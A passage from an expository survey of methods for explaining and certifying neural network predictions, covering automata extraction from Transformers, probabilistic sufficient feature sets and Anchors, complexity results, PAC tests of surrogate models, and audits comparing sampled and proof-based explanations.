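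Here too, an exact answer was feasible. The template gives only 6 × 10 × 11 = 660 sentences, even if each attribute can also be unknown. Judging by the labelling times that Ozaki and colleagues report, querying all of them might take ten minutes. A rule about one occupation concerns 60 sentences, so an auditor could check "nurses are never male" exhaustively with 60 queries.

### Automata from Transformers

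Such guarantees have only recently become possible for Transformers. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes a 2024 method that treats a Transformer as a black box, approximates its behaviour with a continuous-state automaton, and converts that automaton into a finite one.

Whether a Transformer contains a small automaton depends on what it has learned. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports results for Transformers trained on three artificial languages. For two of them, the Transformer was perfectly accurate, and a linear classifier could predict the matching automaton's state from the Transformer's activations. For the third, accuracy never rose above 98.3% and the states overlapped. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found neurons that correspond to an automaton's transitions in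 GPT-2 models with 124 to 744 million parameters, which had been trained to track a changing state step by step. Both studies examine the network's internals, and neither bounds how often the automaton is wrong.

da Silva and Yovine (2026), in *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, extract grammars from Transformers with a sampled PAC test. A finite automaton can follow nested brackets only to a fixed depth, so they use visibly pushdown grammars, which can match opening and closing symbols at any depth. An earlier method, VPL*, learned such grammars from recurrent networks by searching their internal states for counterexamples. Random tests make the method work on anything that accepts or rejects a sequence.

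da Silva and Yovine also found a blind spot in VPL*. When a sequence has badly matched brackets, VPL* records a "no" without asking the network. They changed the method to ask. For a Transformer trained on balanced brackets, the old policy gave an automaton with two states. The new one gave up to 53, because the Transformer accepts some unbalanced sequences. On well-matched sequences, the grammars from the two policies agreed in every test.

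A random test can't correct this blind spot, because it compares the automaton with the recorded answers, including the automatic "no" answers. The two-state automaton could pass with a tiny ε and δ, and the guarantee would be valid for those answers but not for the Transformer. An auditor therefore has to check which inputs reached the network.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) targets language models that assign probabilities to text. It converts a single-layer Transformer into a weighted automaton, which scores each string by combining numbers attached to its transitions. The method fills a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of three, the table needs a row and a column for each of about 125 trillion three-token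 strings.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a black-box test of whether a model's distribution over texts is within ε of a known automaton's, with a failure probability of δ. The number of samples it needs grows almost in proportion to the number of possible strings, so the test is also far from feasible for an ordinary vocabulary. Their theorem states that the test accepts whenever the distance is below ε and rejects whenever it is above. No test with a fixed number of samples can do that, because distances just below and just above ε are practically indistinguishable. They have not yet run the method on a real Transformer.

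## Can a single prediction be explained with high probability instead of certainty?

An exact sufficient set rules out every exception, however rare, and for a handwritten digit it could run to hundreds of pixels. A probabilistic sufficient set is allowed a few exceptions. It is a set S of features that, held at their values in an input v, keep the network's answer with probability at least τ while the other features vary at random:

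Pr( f(z) = f(v) | zᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S ) ≥ τ

The probability on the left is the precision of S, and τ is the precision threshold. Many papers write δ for this threshold, but here δ is the failure probability. At τ = 1, S is an exact sufficient set. Most research assumes yes/no features and treats every combination of the free features as equally likely.

The example neuron has weights 4, 2, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 5, and the input is 1, 1, 1, 1. Guaranteeing the prediction requires fixing at least two features, such as x1 and x2. Fixing x1 alone leaves eight possible inputs, and the neuron fires on seven of them, so the precision is 7/8. Fixing only x2, x3 or x4 gives a precision of 5/8. If the required precision is τ = 0.85, x1 alone is enough to explain the prediction.

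Accepting high probability instead of certainty can make an explanation far shorter. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) describes a neuron with 1,000 inputs, a threshold of 1,250, and weights of 1,000 on the first input and 1 on each of the others. When all inputs are on, guaranteeing the output requires fixing 251 of them, the first and any 250 others. But if only the first is fixed and the other 999 are set at random, about half of those will be on, and the output stays the same with probability above 0.999999.

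### What τ describes, and what ε and δ describe

The pacX guarantee limits how often a whole formula is wrong, so the error rate can still be high within a small region. Precision counts only the inputs that share the fixed values, so it reflects a high error rate among them even if they are rare. It also doesn't measure whether a rule is right about other inputs. For example, the rule "If x1 is on, the neuron fires" is wrong on one input in eight and doesn't cover the case where x1 is off, while the formula "x1" has to be right in that case too.

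Precision depends on the network, the features and the distribution, and it would be the same if nobody ever drew a sample. For the example neuron we can count it. For a large network we have to estimate it, and ε and δ then describe the estimate, with ε as its margin of error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured precision is within ε of the true one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

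samples. For ε = δ = 0.05 this comes to 738. If the network keeps its answer on 93% of them, we can be 95% confident that the true precision is at least 88%. More samples would narrow the margin, but they would not remove the exceptions, which belong to the network.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on how close the precision is to the threshold. About 100 samples are enough to confirm with 95% confidence that x1 passes τ = 0.75, because its precision of 0.875 is well above the threshold. Confirming that it passes τ = 0.85 takes about 2,400.

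### Anchors

The best-known method for finding such sets is *Anchors*, by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018). An anchor is an if-then rule that the input satisfies. To find one, the method needs only the network's answers. It starts with an empty rule and tries adding each available condition. It keeps the few candidates with the highest precision, adds another condition to each, and continues until a rule passes the threshold. If several pass, it prefers the one with the largest coverage, the share of inputs that satisfy the rule.

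Each candidate rule's precision has to be estimated from samples, and drawing the same number for every rule would waste most of them on hopeless ones. Ribeiro and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the best-paying slot machine in as few pulls as possible. Here, a pull means drawing a random input that satisfies a candidate rule and checking whether the network still gives the original answer.

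Their bandit procedure, KL-LUCB, keeps an upper and a lower confidence limit on each candidate's precision. To find the single best candidate, it repeatedly samples the current leader and the rival with the highest upper limit, so rules that look bad early on get few samples. It stops when the rival's upper limit is no more than a chosen margin above the leader's lower limit.

On the example neuron's input 1, 1, 1, 1, the first round compares four conditions, of which x1 has a precision of 7/8 and the other three have 5/8 each. If τ is 0.85, the method should choose "x1", which covers half of all inputs. If τ is 0.95, it has to add a second condition, and any of the other three raises the precision to 1.

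With probability at least 1 − δ, the returned rule has a precision of at least τ on the distribution from which the method draws its samples. Koriche and colleagues point out that reaching this threshold is trivial, since a rule that includes every feature has a precision of 1, and that the search for a short rule comes with no guarantee.

This search can fail on an XOR of two features among many, as the greedy tree learners did. Fixing either relevant feature alone leaves the precision at 1/2, so the search may discard both and end up with a rule much longer than the two conditions needed. The confidence statement would still be true of that longer rule.

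### Fixing more features can lower the precision

Adding a feature to an exact sufficient set never spoils it. Precision is less well behaved. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1 the example neuron just fires, with a sum of 5:

| Features fixed | Precision |
|---|---|
| x1 | 7/8 |
| x1, x2 | 3/4 |
| x1, x2, x3 | 1/2 |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 | 1 |

In this input x2 and x3 are off, which counts against firing. Fixing them takes away the chance that they come on and help.

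The usual way of finding a minimal set, freeing one feature at a time, can therefore fail. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three features. The tree returns 1 unless exactly two features are on, and the input is 1, 1, 1. The precision is 1 with all three features fixed, 1/2 with any one or two fixed, and 5/8 with none fixed. If τ is 5/8, freeing any single feature lowers the precision below the threshold, so the search stops with all three features fixed, even though the empty set meets the threshold.

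### How hard the search is

For neural networks, finding the smallest set of features that passes a precision threshold is NP^PP-hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues proved this for Boolean circuits, which neural networks can simulate. The NP part comes from the number of feature sets to search, and the PP part comes from checking even one of them, since computing its exact precision requires counting over all combinations of the free features.

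Sampling removes most of the second difficulty. Counting is hard only when the precision is extremely close to τ, and users rarely care about such cases. Suppose a method must accept sets with precision at least τ and reject those below τ − 0.05, but may do either in between. A fixed number of samples is then enough to decide each set correctly with high probability, regardless of the number of features.

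Finding the smallest set of features that explains a prediction remains hard even when the explanation only has to hold with high probability. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, where d is the number of features and α is any positive constant. When α is small, such a guarantee would be barely better than returning every feature, which is never off by more than a factor of d.

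The proof encodes a logic problem in a network. Suppose the problem is to decide, as in 3-SAT, whether any assignment makes a formula with 20 variables true. Nine features represent each variable, which counts as true only if all nine are on. The network also has 10,000 extra features. It returns 1 if the formula is true or if all the extra features are on. The input to explain has every feature on.

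- If some assignment makes the formula true, fix the features of the variables that are true in it. Each other variable comes out true by accident with probability 1/512, so the formula holds at least 96% of the time. At most 180 features are enough.
- If no assignment works, the network returns 1 only through the extra features. Leaving even one of them free cuts the precision to 1/2 or less, so for τ = 0.95 the smallest set has 10,000 features.

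An algorithm that always found a set at most 50 times the size of the smallest one could tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle. Wäldchen and colleagues stress that this is a worst-case result. People routinely solve NP-hard problems, and a trained network need not contain a puzzle of this kind. Still, no fast method can guarantee near-smallest sets for every network.

Arenas and colleagues prove that even for decision trees, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimum probabilistic set, whatever the threshold τ, unless P = NP. More surprisingly, under the same assumption, none finds a minimal set either when the user can choose τ. Minimal exact sets are easy to find in a tree, and adding up leaves gives the precision of any given set. The hardness comes from the search alone, because the shortcut of testing features one at a time no longer works.

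The problem is easier for monotone trees, where turning a feature on can never change the answer from 1 to 0. Arenas and colleagues find minimal sets for such trees in polynomial time. They also report that SAT solvers can handle practical trees without this structure.

### A guarantee for most inputs

One way to avoid the hardness is to stop guaranteeing a good explanation for every input. Blanc, Lange and Tan did this in *Provably Efficient, Succinct, and Precise Explanations* (2021), which, according to Koriche and colleagues, links explanations to surrogate trees. If a shallow decision tree agrees closely with the black box, the features the tree tests to reach a decision about an input serve as that input's explanation.

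Suppose the tree disagrees with the network on 1% of all inputs. Even if the disagreements are concentrated in a few leaves, at most 10% of inputs can end up in leaves with a disagreement rate above 10%, or the total would exceed 1%. The tree disagrees with the network on the input being explained in at most a further 1% of cases. For the remaining 89% or more of inputs, the features on the path have a precision of at least 90%.

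The explanations are short compared with the average size of a minimum exact set over all inputs. This average is 2.125 for the example neuron, because 14 of the 16 inputs need two features and the other two need three. If the average is small, the tree can be shallow and the algorithm runs in polynomial time.

The guarantee assumes that inputs are drawn uniformly at random, but patients' records are not. Someone asking about one particular answer also can't tell whether it belongs to the unlucky 11%. Koriche and colleagues draw the same distinction between a guarantee that holds on average and one that holds for each input.

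### Settling for local minimality

A set is locally minimal if it passes the threshold but removing any single feature would make it fail. It may still contain a much smaller set that passes, as the three-feature tree showed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) proves that locally minimal sets can be found in polynomial time for decision trees and several other families of classifiers. For decision trees, settling for local minimality seems to make little difference. In *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations*, Izza, Meel and Marques-Silva (2023) cite earlier experiments in which 99.8% of the sets found this way were proved to be fully minimal.

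Izza and colleagues extend the approach to random forests, which are collections of trees that vote, and to binarized neural networks. They start with all the features or with an exact sufficient set, free one feature at a time, and keep it free if the estimated precision stays above τ. They estimate the precision in one of two ways:

- Sampling sets the free features at random and asks the model for its answer. The estimate is within ε of the true precision.
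- Approximate model counting translates the model into logic and uses a solver to estimate how many inputs keep the answer. The estimate is within a factor of 1 + ε.

Either way, each estimate may fail with probability at most δ/m, where m is the number of features, so the finished set has a precision of at least about τ − ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Izza and colleagues call the counting guarantee stronger. That is true for low precisions, but near 1 the two guarantees are almost the same, since a 5% relative error at 0.99 is 0.0495, close to an absolute error of 0.05.

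The published algorithm tests each feature only once, which is enough to make an exact set minimal but not a probabilistic one. Suppose it starts with all the features of the input 1, 0, 0, 1, with τ = 0.85, and tries x4 first. Freeing x4 would leave a precision of 1/2, so x4 stays. The algorithm then frees x2 and x3 and keeps x1, which gives {x1, x4}, although x1 alone has a precision of 7/8. Going through the features again until no more can be freed would fix this, but it would require more estimates.

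The binarized networks each told two handwritten digits apart, in images reduced to black and white. With a threshold of 0.99 and approximate counting, the average results were:

| Digits | Pixels, exact set | Pixels, τ = 0.99 | Time for τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 28.8 | 10.1 | 345 s |
| 1 and 6 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 126 s |
| 1 and 8 | 29.3 | 12.5 | 150 s |
| 2 and 6 | 18.6 | 12.0 | 28 s |
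| 2 and 8 | 29.6 | 12.6 | 169 s |
| 3 and 8 | 29.7 | 11.8 | 118 s |
| 4 and 9 | 26.1 | 9.8 | 88 s |

Requiring 99% probability instead of certainty removed between about a third and two thirds of the pixels from the explanations, but it did not save time. The exact sets took about half a second each, while on the digits 0 and 8 the probabilistic search hit its time limit for 11 of 100 images. The 99% also refers to images in which the pixels outside the explanation are randomly black or white, and such images look nothing like digits.

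Sampling was much faster. On random forests with τ = 0.95, it cut the average explanation from 12.3 features to 3.2 on a German credit dataset and from 21.5 to 2.9 on ionosphere radar data, in less than seven seconds on average. On a parity task, which is an XOR of several features, it cut the average only from 6.8 to 6.4, because letting any one relevant feature vary makes both answers equally likely.

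### A random threshold for linear models

Subercaseaux and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds provably smallest feature sets, but only for linear models, which amount to a single threshold neuron. To find the best set of any given size, the algorithm scores each feature by how much its current value supports the answer and takes the highest-scoring ones. On the example neuron's input 1, 1, 1, 1, the scores are 4, 2, 2 and 1, and the precision is 1/2 with no features, 7/8 with the top feature, and 1 with the top two.

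Finally, the algorithm uses binary search to find where this sequence crosses τ, estimating each precision by sampling. Sampling fails if a precision lies almost exactly at the threshold. With τ = 0.875, for example, no number of samples could reliably determine whether x1 alone passes.

Subercaseaux and colleagues therefore pick a new threshold at random between τ − ε and τ + ε. If that range is 0.825 to 0.925, the algorithm is equally likely to return x1 alone or add a second feature. Either answer is the smallest possible for the threshold used, and the random threshold is unlikely to fall where sampling is inconclusive. They argue that a rejected loan applicant wouldn't mind whether the explanation holds for 95% of similar applicants or for 94.9997%.

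The algorithm succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ, in time roughly proportional to d/(ε²δ²), which is polynomial but still large. For 500 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives more than 100 million samples at each step, and Subercaseaux and colleagues acknowledge that such settings already require a lot of computation. A small change in the probability threshold can also greatly change the explanation's length. In their neuron with 1,000 inputs, raising the threshold from 0.999999 to 1 lengthens the explanation from one feature to 251.

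The technique does not work for networks with hidden layers. Kozachinskiy showed in 2023 that even this relaxed problem is hard to approximate for decision trees, and Subercaseaux and colleagues note that the result extends to neural networks. They also prove that, for linear models, every locally minimal set is minimal. The method of Izza and colleagues therefore finds minimal sets for these models, provided it repeats its pass and its estimates are correct.

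### Weights instead of fixed features

A set of features shows which features mattered, but not how much each one changed the prediction or in which direction. Koriche and colleagues therefore explain a prediction with a weighted sum of at most k yes/no features. In their example, a bank's model sets a customer's interest rate at 8%, and the explanation is that a low debt ratio subtracts 3 percentage points and a short credit history adds 11. The contributions must add up exactly to the model's output for that customer. They call this requirement anchoring, but it is unrelated to Ribeiro and colleagues' anchor rules.

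The goal is to keep the relevance error low. For a classifier, this is the share of inputs with the same weighted sum as the original input that get a different answer. If the weights can't cancel one another out, the inputs with the same weighted sum are those that match the original on all k features, and the relevance error is 1 minus the precision. Minimising this error for a neural network is NP^PP-hard, as it is for sets.

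They minimise a fidelity error instead. This is the average squared gap between the weighted sum and the network's output over all inputs near the original, scaled so that confusing the two classes counts as 1. It takes only random inputs and the network's answers to measure. The relevance error is at most

(1 + e^(−σ))ᵏ × fidelity error

where a larger σ again keeps the random inputs closer to the original. This is the same factor that limits how much error a small region can hide. Anchoring is what makes the bound hold for weighted sums, because it forces the sum to equal the network's original answer on every input that the relevance error counts.

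With k = 5 and a fidelity error of 5%, the factor at σ = 0 is 32, which gives a useless bound of 160%. A bound of 10% would require a fidelity error of about 0.3%. At σ = 2, each feature differs from the original with a probability of about 12%. The factor falls to about 1.9, and the same fidelity error of 5% guarantees a relevance error of at most 9.4%. The bound is informative only for inputs that share most of their features with the original.

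Koriche and colleagues find the weights in two ways. The first uses a MILP solver, which can prove that its explanation is the best one for the sample. The second, iterative hard thresholding, repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, then keeps at most k of them and restores the anchoring. The solver proved optimality on every task with up to 69 features but on only two of 60 tasks with 149 or more. The thresholding method took about a tenth of a second even with 1,652 features, and its errors were almost the same as the solver's.

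The experiments compared both with LIME (2016) and MAPLE (2018), two established methods that also fit a linear model around an input. LIME weights random inputs by their closeness to the original, and MAPLE uses a random forest to decide which inputs count as close. The experiments used neural networks for 16 datasets, half classification and half regression, and explained ten inputs per dataset, with k = 5, σ = 1 and 5,000 samples per explanation.

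| Relevance error | Solver | Thresholding | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.7% | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| Heart disease | 7.0% | 6.7% | 12.4% |
| Adult (census) | 9.4% | 9.7% | 13.6% |
| Musk (molecules) | 10.2% | 10.3% | 13.3% |
| Nomao (place records) | 22.5% | 22.8% | 40.5% |

LIME had a higher relevance error than the solver on 15 of the 16 datasets and tied on the last. At the median, its error was 1.3 times as high as the solver's. Its fidelity error was often lower, because its sum does not have to match the network's answer on the input being explained, and it failed to match in all 160 cases. More data did not help. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the sample size, their methods did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000. MAPLE failed to match the network's answer in 84% of cases and did not keep to the limit of five features, using almost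 600 on average for one dataset.

The comparison uses the measure that the new methods were designed to reduce. The averages are also rough, because they cover only ten inputs per dataset. On the Adult dataset, the spread between inputs was larger than the gap between LIME and the solver. Still, the result was consistent across 15 of the 16 datasets.

The low relevance errors in the table come from direct measurement on random inputs, and the formal bound contributed little. At σ = 1, the bound multiplies the solver's fidelity error by about 4.8. Fidelity errors on the eight classification tasks ranged from 10.6% to 22.7%, so the guaranteed upper limit on the relevance error ranges from 51% to more than 100%. The theoretical sample sizes are also conservative. For five features out of 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theory requires about 2.9 million samples, while in the experiments the errors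 stopped improving after 1,000 to 5,000.

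## What does the probabilistic guarantee add, and what does it leave uncovered?

The methods so far fall into four families:

| Family | Access needed | Guarantee | Inputs covered | What limits network size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box extraction | Weights and activations | Usually none; researchers measure fidelity | The examples used for measuring | Rules multiply with depth, and most layers have no short, accurate rules |
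| Black-box extraction | Answers only | Usually none; researchers measure fidelity | The examples used for measuring | Nothing directly, but an accurate tree may be too large to read |
| Logical proof | Weights | No exceptions | All inputs in the allowed ranges, or all within a radius of one input | Solver time, which has kept proofs to a few million weights |
| PAC sampling | Answers only | Error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ | Random inputs from a distribution D | Nothing directly, but the search for a formula can time out, as pacX's did |

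A few extraction methods are exact, such as subset search on a single threshold neuron. Otherwise, PAC sampling is the only family that offers a guarantee without access to the weights. Explanations from the other families can also be tested by sampling to get the same guarantee, because the test doesn't depend on how the explanation was found.

### Certifying a finished surrogate

Suppose an auditor receives a surrogate for a network. It could come from Trepan, from ECLAIRE or from an expert's guess. The auditor draws n fresh inputs from D and compares the surrogate's answers with the network's. If they agree on every input, the surrogate's error is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ, as long as

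n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

Twelve inputs are enough for ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and 60 are enough for ε = δ = 0.05. As with pacX, the number of inputs needed doesn't depend on the size of the network.

The surrogate fails this test if it disagrees with the network even once, but with a larger sample the auditor can allow some disagreements. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on 20 of 1,000 fresh inputs, its error is at most about 2.9%, with 95% confidence. At any higher error rate, the chance of seeing 20 or fewer disagreements would be below 5%. Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound of 5.9% because its margin is the same however low the measured error is.

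Sampling would fill some of the gaps in the evidence on extracted rules. For example, the published accuracies are consistent with the DistilBERT rules having a fidelity anywhere between about 61% and almost 100%. Running the rules and the network on 1,000 fresh tweets would give an estimate of the fidelity to within about three percentage points.

TrePAC needed 124 to 546 inputs, whereas 12 are enough here at the same ε and δ, because TrePAC also uses its sample to choose the tree. The union bound requires roughly 132 inputs for trees with three tests, about 120 to account for the choice among possible trees and about 12 to check the chosen tree. But an auditor needs those 12 in addition to any inputs used to build the tree.

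The saving requires fresh inputs. An auditor who adjusts a surrogate after a failed test and retests it on the same sample is selecting it to match that sample, as TrePAC does. Comparing several finished surrogates on one sample, however, takes few extra inputs. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, 24 inputs are enough for ten surrogates, provided all ten existed before the auditor drew the sample. The inputs must also be independent, since a thousand consecutive frames from one video may provide little more evidence than a single frame.

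### Errors too rare to sample

Certifying an error of at most one in a million, with 95% confidence, takes about 3 million inputs without a disagreement. Running them would take 50 minutes for a small network that gives a thousand answers per second and 35 days for a language model that takes a second per answer. A surrogate would need a true error of about one in four million to have an even chance of passing.

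Sampling is therefore a poor way to rule out rare failures, such as a network that accepts one secret password. If a solver can handle the network, it can search for such an input directly, however rarely sampling would find it.

### When the inputs change

A PAC guarantee applies to the distribution D that supplied the sample. Under another distribution D′, the error can be larger:

error under D′ ≤ error under D + TV(D, D′)

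TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ give to any one set of inputs.

The rule "x1" is wrong on two of the example neuron's 16 inputs, one of which is 1, 0, 0, 0, so its error is 12.5% when all inputs are equally likely. If ten percentage points of probability move to 1, 0, 0, 0 from inputs that the rule gets right, the total variation distance is 0.1 and the error rises to 22.5%, the most that the bound allows. If all the probability moves to that input, the error is 100%.

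This bound is often no help. Two cameras with slightly different brightness settings could produce sets of images that never overlap. The distance would then be 1, its maximum, even if the surrogate worked equally well on both. Repeating the test on the new data is usually easier. A hospital that takes over a network and its surrogate from another hospital can run both on its own patients' records. It doesn't need diagnoses, because the test compares the surrogate's outputs with the network's.

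### Same answers, different computation

Even a rule that matches the network on every input wouldn't show how the network computes its answers. A lookup table with 16 rows gives the same answers as the example neuron without adding up any weights.

The difference between matching answers and matching reasons matters most when some combinations of features never occur. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, give an example with two features, which we can think of as rain and a wet road. The classifier uses only the rain feature, and rain always makes the road wet. "The road is dry" is therefore enough to guarantee the classifier's answer, although the classifier doesn't use the state of the road. Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous. Anyone who took this one as the classifier's real reason would predict the wrong answer if it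 rained but a roof kept the road dry.

Random tests on real days would certify the explanation, and a solver restricted to possible days would prove it. The white-box methods DeepRED and ECLAIRE look inside the network, but they fit trees to the recorded outputs of hidden neurons, so their rules can pick up the same kind of coincidence.

### Two audits of Anchors

Anchors estimates a rule's precision from samples because an exact calculation is infeasible for an arbitrary model and distribution, according to *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early paper on the method. For a small binarized network, however, a solver can closely approximate the precision by counting the inputs that satisfy the rule and how many of them leave the network's answer unchanged.

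In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues did this for 300 inputs from each of three datasets, using networks with about 25 neurons per layer. Anchors reported an average precision above 0.99. The precision calculated by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 on loans, 0.25 on reoffending and 0.34 on the Adult census data, so a typical rule for Adult held for only about 65% of the inputs it covered.

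Unlucky samples can't explain gaps this large, because they should affect only a small share of the rules. A change of distribution is a more likely cause. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) defines an anchor's precision as a probability over a chosen distribution. Anchors uses the distribution it samples from, while the audit gave every combination of features equal weight. If Anchors' estimates were right for its own distribution, the two distributions must differ on Adult by an average total variation distance of at least 0.34. When Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that differed from the original in at most half of the remaining features, the gaps shrank to 0.08 on loans, 0.21 on reoffending and 0.20 on Adult.

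The audit's own precision estimates are uncertain, because each is a ratio of two counts and the counting tool guarantees each count only to within a factor of 1.8, with 80% confidence. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the tool's actual error was about 4%. That accuracy would be enough to support their conclusion, but the earlier tests don't prove that the tool was as accurate in this audit.

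Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied a stricter test in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*. They used a solver to check whether any possible input satisfies the rule but gets a different answer. They worked with boosted trees instead of neural networks, and checked one explanation for every distinct input in five datasets, as well as explanations from LIME. When the solver found an exception, they repaired the explanation by adding and removing features until no exceptions remained.

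| Dataset | LIME explanations with an exception | Anchors rules with an exception | Conditions, Anchors | Conditions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 61.3% | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 24.0% | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 94.1% | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 71.9% | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

These figures don't show that Anchors falls short of its guarantee, because a single exception is enough to fail a rule and the guarantee allows exceptions. A rule with a precision of 95% should fail this test. Making the explanations certain for these models required between 0.1 and 6.8 extra conditions per explanation. Repairs took less than half a second on average for four of the datasets and about eight seconds for German credit.

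Some of the exceptions are real cases. Anchors explained why a model classified a pit viper as a reptile with the rule "no hair, no milk, no teeth and no fins". A toad in the same dataset also satisfies this rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian. The repaired rule requires no milk, no fins, no feathers, no legs, a backbone and a tail. Other exceptions may be combinations of features that never occur. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* that the estimated correctness of Anchors and LIME can improve considerably when the check excludes impossible combinations.

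### Proofs and samples compared on images

*VeriX* (2022) compares its proof-based explanations with those from Anchors and LIME on handwritten digits and traffic signs:

| Method | Pixels, digits | Time, digits | Pixels, signs | Time, signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriX | 181 | 175 s | 357 | 854 s |
| Anchors | 495 | 13 s | 558 | 26 s |
| LIME | 433 | 9 s | 453 | 8 s |

VeriX's explanations are the smallest and the only ones with a proof, but they take 13 to 33 times as long to produce as those from Anchors. They are smaller partly because Anchors selects whole segments of an image and so can't drop individual pixels.

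To test Anchors' explanations, the experimenters kept the pixels in each explanation and replaced the rest with pixels from other images in the dataset. For 85% of the digit explanations and 72% of the traffic-sign explanations, the network's answer stayed the same through all of the first ten replacements. After 1,000 replacements, those figures fell to 37% and 15%. The results table lists VeriX at 100%.

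That comparison is uneven. VeriX's proofs cover changes to each pixel of at most 5% of its range for digits and 0.5% for traffic signs. They don't cover replacing the whole background, and the experimenters didn't test VeriX's explanations that way. Surviving 1,000 replacements is also a far higher standard than Anchors aims for. A rule with 99.9% precision would have only a 37% chance of surviving all 1,000, and one with 95% precision would survive ten about 60% of the time. The results are therefore compatible with Anchors' usual threshold of 95%, although they rule out anything close to certainty.

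The size of VeriX's explanations depends just as much on the chosen radius. For one handwritten 0, the method could free every pixel once the radius was reduced to 1%, leaving an empty explanation. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), which introduced VeriX+, reports smaller explanations and shorter running times.

### Sampled explanations that contradict each other

Some methods accept an explanation if no input in a fixed sample contradicts it. Amgoud, Cooper and Debbaoui (2024), in *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers*, prove that no such method can meet all of these requirements, which they call axioms:

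- **Feasibility:** an explanation uses only feature values of the input it explains.
- **Success:** every input in the sample gets an explanation.
- **Irreducibility:** an explanation contains no feature that the sample shows to be unnecessary.
- **Coherence:** no possible input satisfies two explanations for different classes.

The proof needs only three inputs, each with two features. Suppose the sample contains (0, 1) in class A, (1, 0) in class B and (0, 0) in class C. "The second feature is 1" is enough to explain why (0, 1) is in class A, because no other input in the sample has that value. It is the only irreducible explanation, since "the first feature is 0" is also true of (0, 0), which is in class C. Likewise, the only irreducible explanation for (1, 0) is "the first feature is 1". But the input (1, 1) satisfies both explanations, and it can't belong to both classes.

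In Cooper and Amgoud's example, a method might explain that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle isn't because it lays eggs. These explanations conflict for a platypus, which does both.

Amgoud and colleagues suggest giving up irreducibility, since people affected by a decision need an explanation and it should not be wrong. This can make explanations very long. In a dataset of 101 zoo animals with 16 features, "gives milk" is enough to separate the antelope from every animal that isn't a mammal. The antelope's explanation grew to 14 features when they required that no other valid explanation could conflict with it.

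They also tried fitting a decision tree that classifies every animal in the sample correctly, then explaining the tree's answers. The antelope is then a mammal because it gives milk, and the crow is a bird because it has feathers and gives no milk. These explanations are short and can't conflict, because a tree gives only one answer per input. But they explain the tree, which may disagree with the original classifier outside the sample. A tree certified by a test on fresh inputs would offer both explanations that don't conflict and a bound on how often it disagrees with the classifier.

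A PAC guarantee also limits how often two rules can conflict. Suppose two rules predict different classes, and each makes a wrong prediction on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Whenever both rules apply, at least one is wrong, so they can conflict on at most a fraction 2ε of all inputs.

Larger samples don't remove the problem. Amgoud and colleagues prove that a method that always returns irreducible explanations must sometimes withdraw one when the sample grows. For example, if the sample contains only (0, 0) in class A and (0, 1) in class B, the explanation for the first input is "the second feature is 0". Adding (1, 0) in class B makes this explanation invalid.

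Proofs over all inputs avoid both problems because they rule out counterexamples, but sampling is much faster. Finding a minimal explanation for a sample of m inputs with n features takes time at most proportional to mn², while a proof requires solving a hard problem for each feature tested.

### Restricting proofs to realistic inputs

Proofs over all inputs also cover inputs that never occur, but constraints can exclude those. A set S is then sufficient if

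for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, and x satisfies the constraints, then f(x) = c

In the example neuron, excluding the single input (1, 0, 0, 0) makes "x1" a proved explanation for (1, 1, 1, 1).

Yu and colleagues find such constraints automatically by searching the training data for if-then rules without exceptions. In census data, for instance, everyone whose relationship is "husband" is also married. On binarized networks, these constraints reduced the average size of the smallest explanations from 7.5 features to 3.0 on Adult, from 7.0 to 4.0 on recidivism, from 4.4 to 2.8 on Compas, and from 4.4 to 2.5 on lending. They also made the explanations faster to compute.

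Constraints make contrastive explanations, which list what would have to change for a different answer, longer. In one example, a man is separated and has the relationship "not in family". Without constraints, changing his status to "married" is enough to change the model's answer. But no married man in the data is listed as "not in family", so a realistic change must alter both features. On Adult, the average contrastive explanation for the binarized network grew from 1.4 features to 2.15.

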